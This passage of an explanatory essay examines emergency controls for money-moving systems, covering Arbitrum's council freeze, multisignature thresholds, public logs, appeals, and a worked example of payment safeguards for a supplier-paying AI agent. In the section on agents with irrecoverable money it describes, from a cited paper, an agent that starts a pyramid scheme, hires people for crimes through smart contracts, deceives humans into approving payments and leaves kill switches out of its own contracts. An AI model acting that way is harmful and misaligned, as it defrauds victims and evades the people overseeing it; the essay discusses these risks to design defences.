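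Several people who replied to the announcement approved of the freeze but worried that the council could have used the same function on any other account. Arbitrum's constitution restricts emergency actions to a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in one of its networks. In its report, the council mentions no such vulnerability, only stolen money on an otherwise working network. Most people supported the purpose for which the members stretched their mandate, but no code would have stopped them from doing the same for a worse reason.

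A narrow power would have been safer, but it might not have saved the ether. The council could have paused the whole network, which would have harmed every other user. A designer who wants a more precise emergency power has to guess what people will need it for.

### Several keyholders

Requiring several people to agree makes theft and abuse harder, but it also makes the group slower. If each member independently has a 70 percent chance of being reachable at a given moment, a council that needs four of its eight members can act immediately about 94 percent of the time. A council that needs nine of twelve can do so only about 49 percent of the time.

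A low threshold therefore suits a power that can only stop things, while a high one suits a power that can do nearly anything. The same system can use both, for example by letting one person pause an agent but requiring two to restart it.

Arbitrum's council took about two hours to complete an emergency upgrade in October 2025 and nearly three days to complete the one in May 2026. Arbitrum says no money was at risk in either case, so the slower response may reflect a less urgent problem.

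The keyholders also have to be independent of one another. Arbitrum's token holders elect six members each year, and the constitution advises against giving more than three seats to any organisation or related group, because four members could block a decision. Independent keyholders should also use different equipment, since Bybit's signers all trusted the same altered website.

### Public logs

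After an emergency action, Arbitrum's council must publish a full explanation, so its members know in advance they will have to defend their actions. Token holders can remove them or reduce their powers. People can also check a log to see whether someone often uses an emergency power for ordinary business.

A log records a mistake only after it has happened, and helps only if somebody reads it. Publishing the full log may also reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. A company could instead give the full log to an outside auditor and publish how often people used each override and why.

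### Notice and appeal

When code refuses an agent's action or freezes a person's account, it should give the reason. The airline's gates sent the agent an explanation with each refusal so that it could try something else. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from this feedback rather than from the refusals themselves. The agent that never got past its refusals needed something more, such as a rule that passes the case to an employee after three attempts.

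The firms in the market experiment could recover without asking anyone. Warnings expired after a set time, and a fined firm could return to good standing by behaving well. Automatic recovery is predictable and takes little effort to run, but it assumes the program was right to penalise the firm.

If the program or the council makes a mistake, appealing to people can be very slow. Arbitrum's council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens on the day of the Binance theft, and Binance asked for them back on 5 November. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a wait of at least 18 days. Binance could not get the money before 22 December, 47 days after asking, and a court injunction may delay it further.

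Nine people can thus freeze money quickly, but they can't give it to a friend without breaking their own rules. Someone whose money they froze by mistake would face a daunting procedure to get it back. A formal proposal needs the backing of at least a million tokens, and this kind of decision needs votes representing at least 150 million. Binance also had to promise to cover the legal risks of the people who release the money. An ordinary user would do better with a named person who must respond within a few days.

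### Agents with money that nobody can recall

These choices matter more when an AI agent uses money that moves irreversibly. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe an agent that someone has told to increase its holdings. The agent starts a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract. Bill Marino, the author of the 2016 escape-hatch proposal, and the computer scientist Ari Juels see three new kinds of harm in this:

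- *Autonomy.* No bank can refuse the agent's transactions or reverse them. The contract may continue to attract victims after someone has switched off the agent.
- *Anonymity.* An account on a blockchain doesn't show who controls it, so investigators may be unable to find the agent or even tell that an AI is responsible.
- *Automaticity.* A smart contract can guarantee payment to strangers who would never trust the agent. The agent could therefore use one to hire people for a crime, and the offer could remain open after the agent is gone.

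Marino and Juels call for developers to test agents before giving them such access. They also call for spending limits, wallets that need several signatures, monitoring, reversible transactions, and kill switches for the contracts that agents create. They suggest human approval for unusual payments, but warn that an agent might deceive people into approving them without a proper check.

The paper includes the main objections to its own argument, which are that agents often have to pass through an exchange to spend their money, that ledgers are public, and that people have reversed transactions before. The freezes and rollbacks of 2025 and 2026 strengthen these objections considerably. But those interventions required a large theft and somebody willing to act, and a pyramid scheme that takes 50 dollars from each victim may never get that attention.

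A more basic weakness of a kill switch is that an agent that writes its own contract can leave the switch out, and a malicious agent has good reason to. The switch therefore works best when the agent can create contracts only through a gate that inserts it. Keeping the secret keys in that gate, rather than giving them to the agent, would prevent most of the harms that Marino and Juels describe, if the agent can't get cryptocurrency elsewhere.

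### Who answers for each assumption

Even a good combination of code and people relies on assumptions about things that neither controls, such as that a bank will enforce its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues advise the parties to write down each assumption before they sign, along with who accepts responsibility for it, what evidence supports it, and what will happen if it turns out to be false.

Such a record is useful even without mathematical proof. If a payment company changes who may use its system, the record shows which contracts somebody has to check again. It can also show that nobody has accepted responsibility for an important assumption. But a promise to pay for a failure is not evidence that the failure won't happen, and compensation can't undo some failures, such as the leak of a secret.

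Some responses can be automatic. For example, a program could compare the payments an agent requested with the bank's statement and refund any difference from a reserve fund. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this program needs the same scrutiny as every other tool, since an attacker could falsify a statement to trigger a refund.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a furniture maker with 40 suppliers wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. The company uses an ordinary bank account, which gives it some chance of recalling a mistaken payment.

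- *The gate* holds the bank credentials. It pays an invoice only once, only to an account on an approved list, and only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery record. Payments above 1,000 euros wait for one working day. New bank details wait for three, while the bookkeeper phones the supplier on the old number.
- *The cap* is 10,000 euros a day. The bank enforces it separately, so it still works if the gate fails.
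- *The pause.* The owner, the bookkeeper or an outside accountant can each stop all payments for up to three working days. Restarting early or extending the pause takes two of them. The pause can't send money anywhere, and changing the gate's rules requires both the owner and the accountant.
- *Complaints.* A supplier whose invoice the gate refuses receives the reason and can appeal to the accountant, who must answer within two working days. The accountant also receives the full log.

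| What goes wrong | What catches it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay a 900-euro invoice again because the first attempt seemed to fail | The gate | No loss |
| A forged email gives new bank details for a supplier owed 8,000 euros | The wait and the phone call | No loss if the bookkeeper makes the call |
| A bug in the gate lets a hijacked agent pay any account | The bank's cap, then a pause | Up to 40,000 euros over a weekend |
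| The gate refuses a genuine invoice because the goods arrived in two deliveries | The appeal | The supplier waits |
| Someone steals the bookkeeper's login and stops all payments | The limits on the pause | Up to three working days without payments |
| A warehouse worker records false deliveries from a friend's company on the approved list | Perhaps the accountant, by reading the log | Every payment until then |

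The 40,000 euros assume that the attack begins on Friday evening and that the bookkeeper notices on Monday morning, so the attacker can use four daily limits:

4 × 10,000 = 40,000 euros

If the bank makes no payments at weekends, the figure falls to 20,000. The company can decide whether it could survive that loss, which is easier than estimating how likely the gate is to have a bug.

The owner should also record the main assumptions:

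| Assumption | Who answers for it | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank enforces the cap | The bank | Its contract and a test payment above the limit | The bank refunds the excess |
| The agent has no other way to pay | The company's IT manager | A list of every card and password | Pause, then replace the credentials |
| Delivery records are true | The warehouse manager | A stock count every three months | Check every payment since the last count |

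The stock count is the best defence against the dishonest warehouse worker, whose invoices would pass the gate. If the company counts every three months and the false invoices total 400 euros a week, it could lose about 5,200 euros before anyone notices. Counting every month would reduce this to about 1,700 euros, but the owner has to decide whether that is worth the extra work.

The suppliers get less protection than the company. The gate makes the agent pay correctly, and the appeal gives suppliers someone to complain to, but the owner can still replace the accountant or close the bank account. If the owner refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier will have to go to court.
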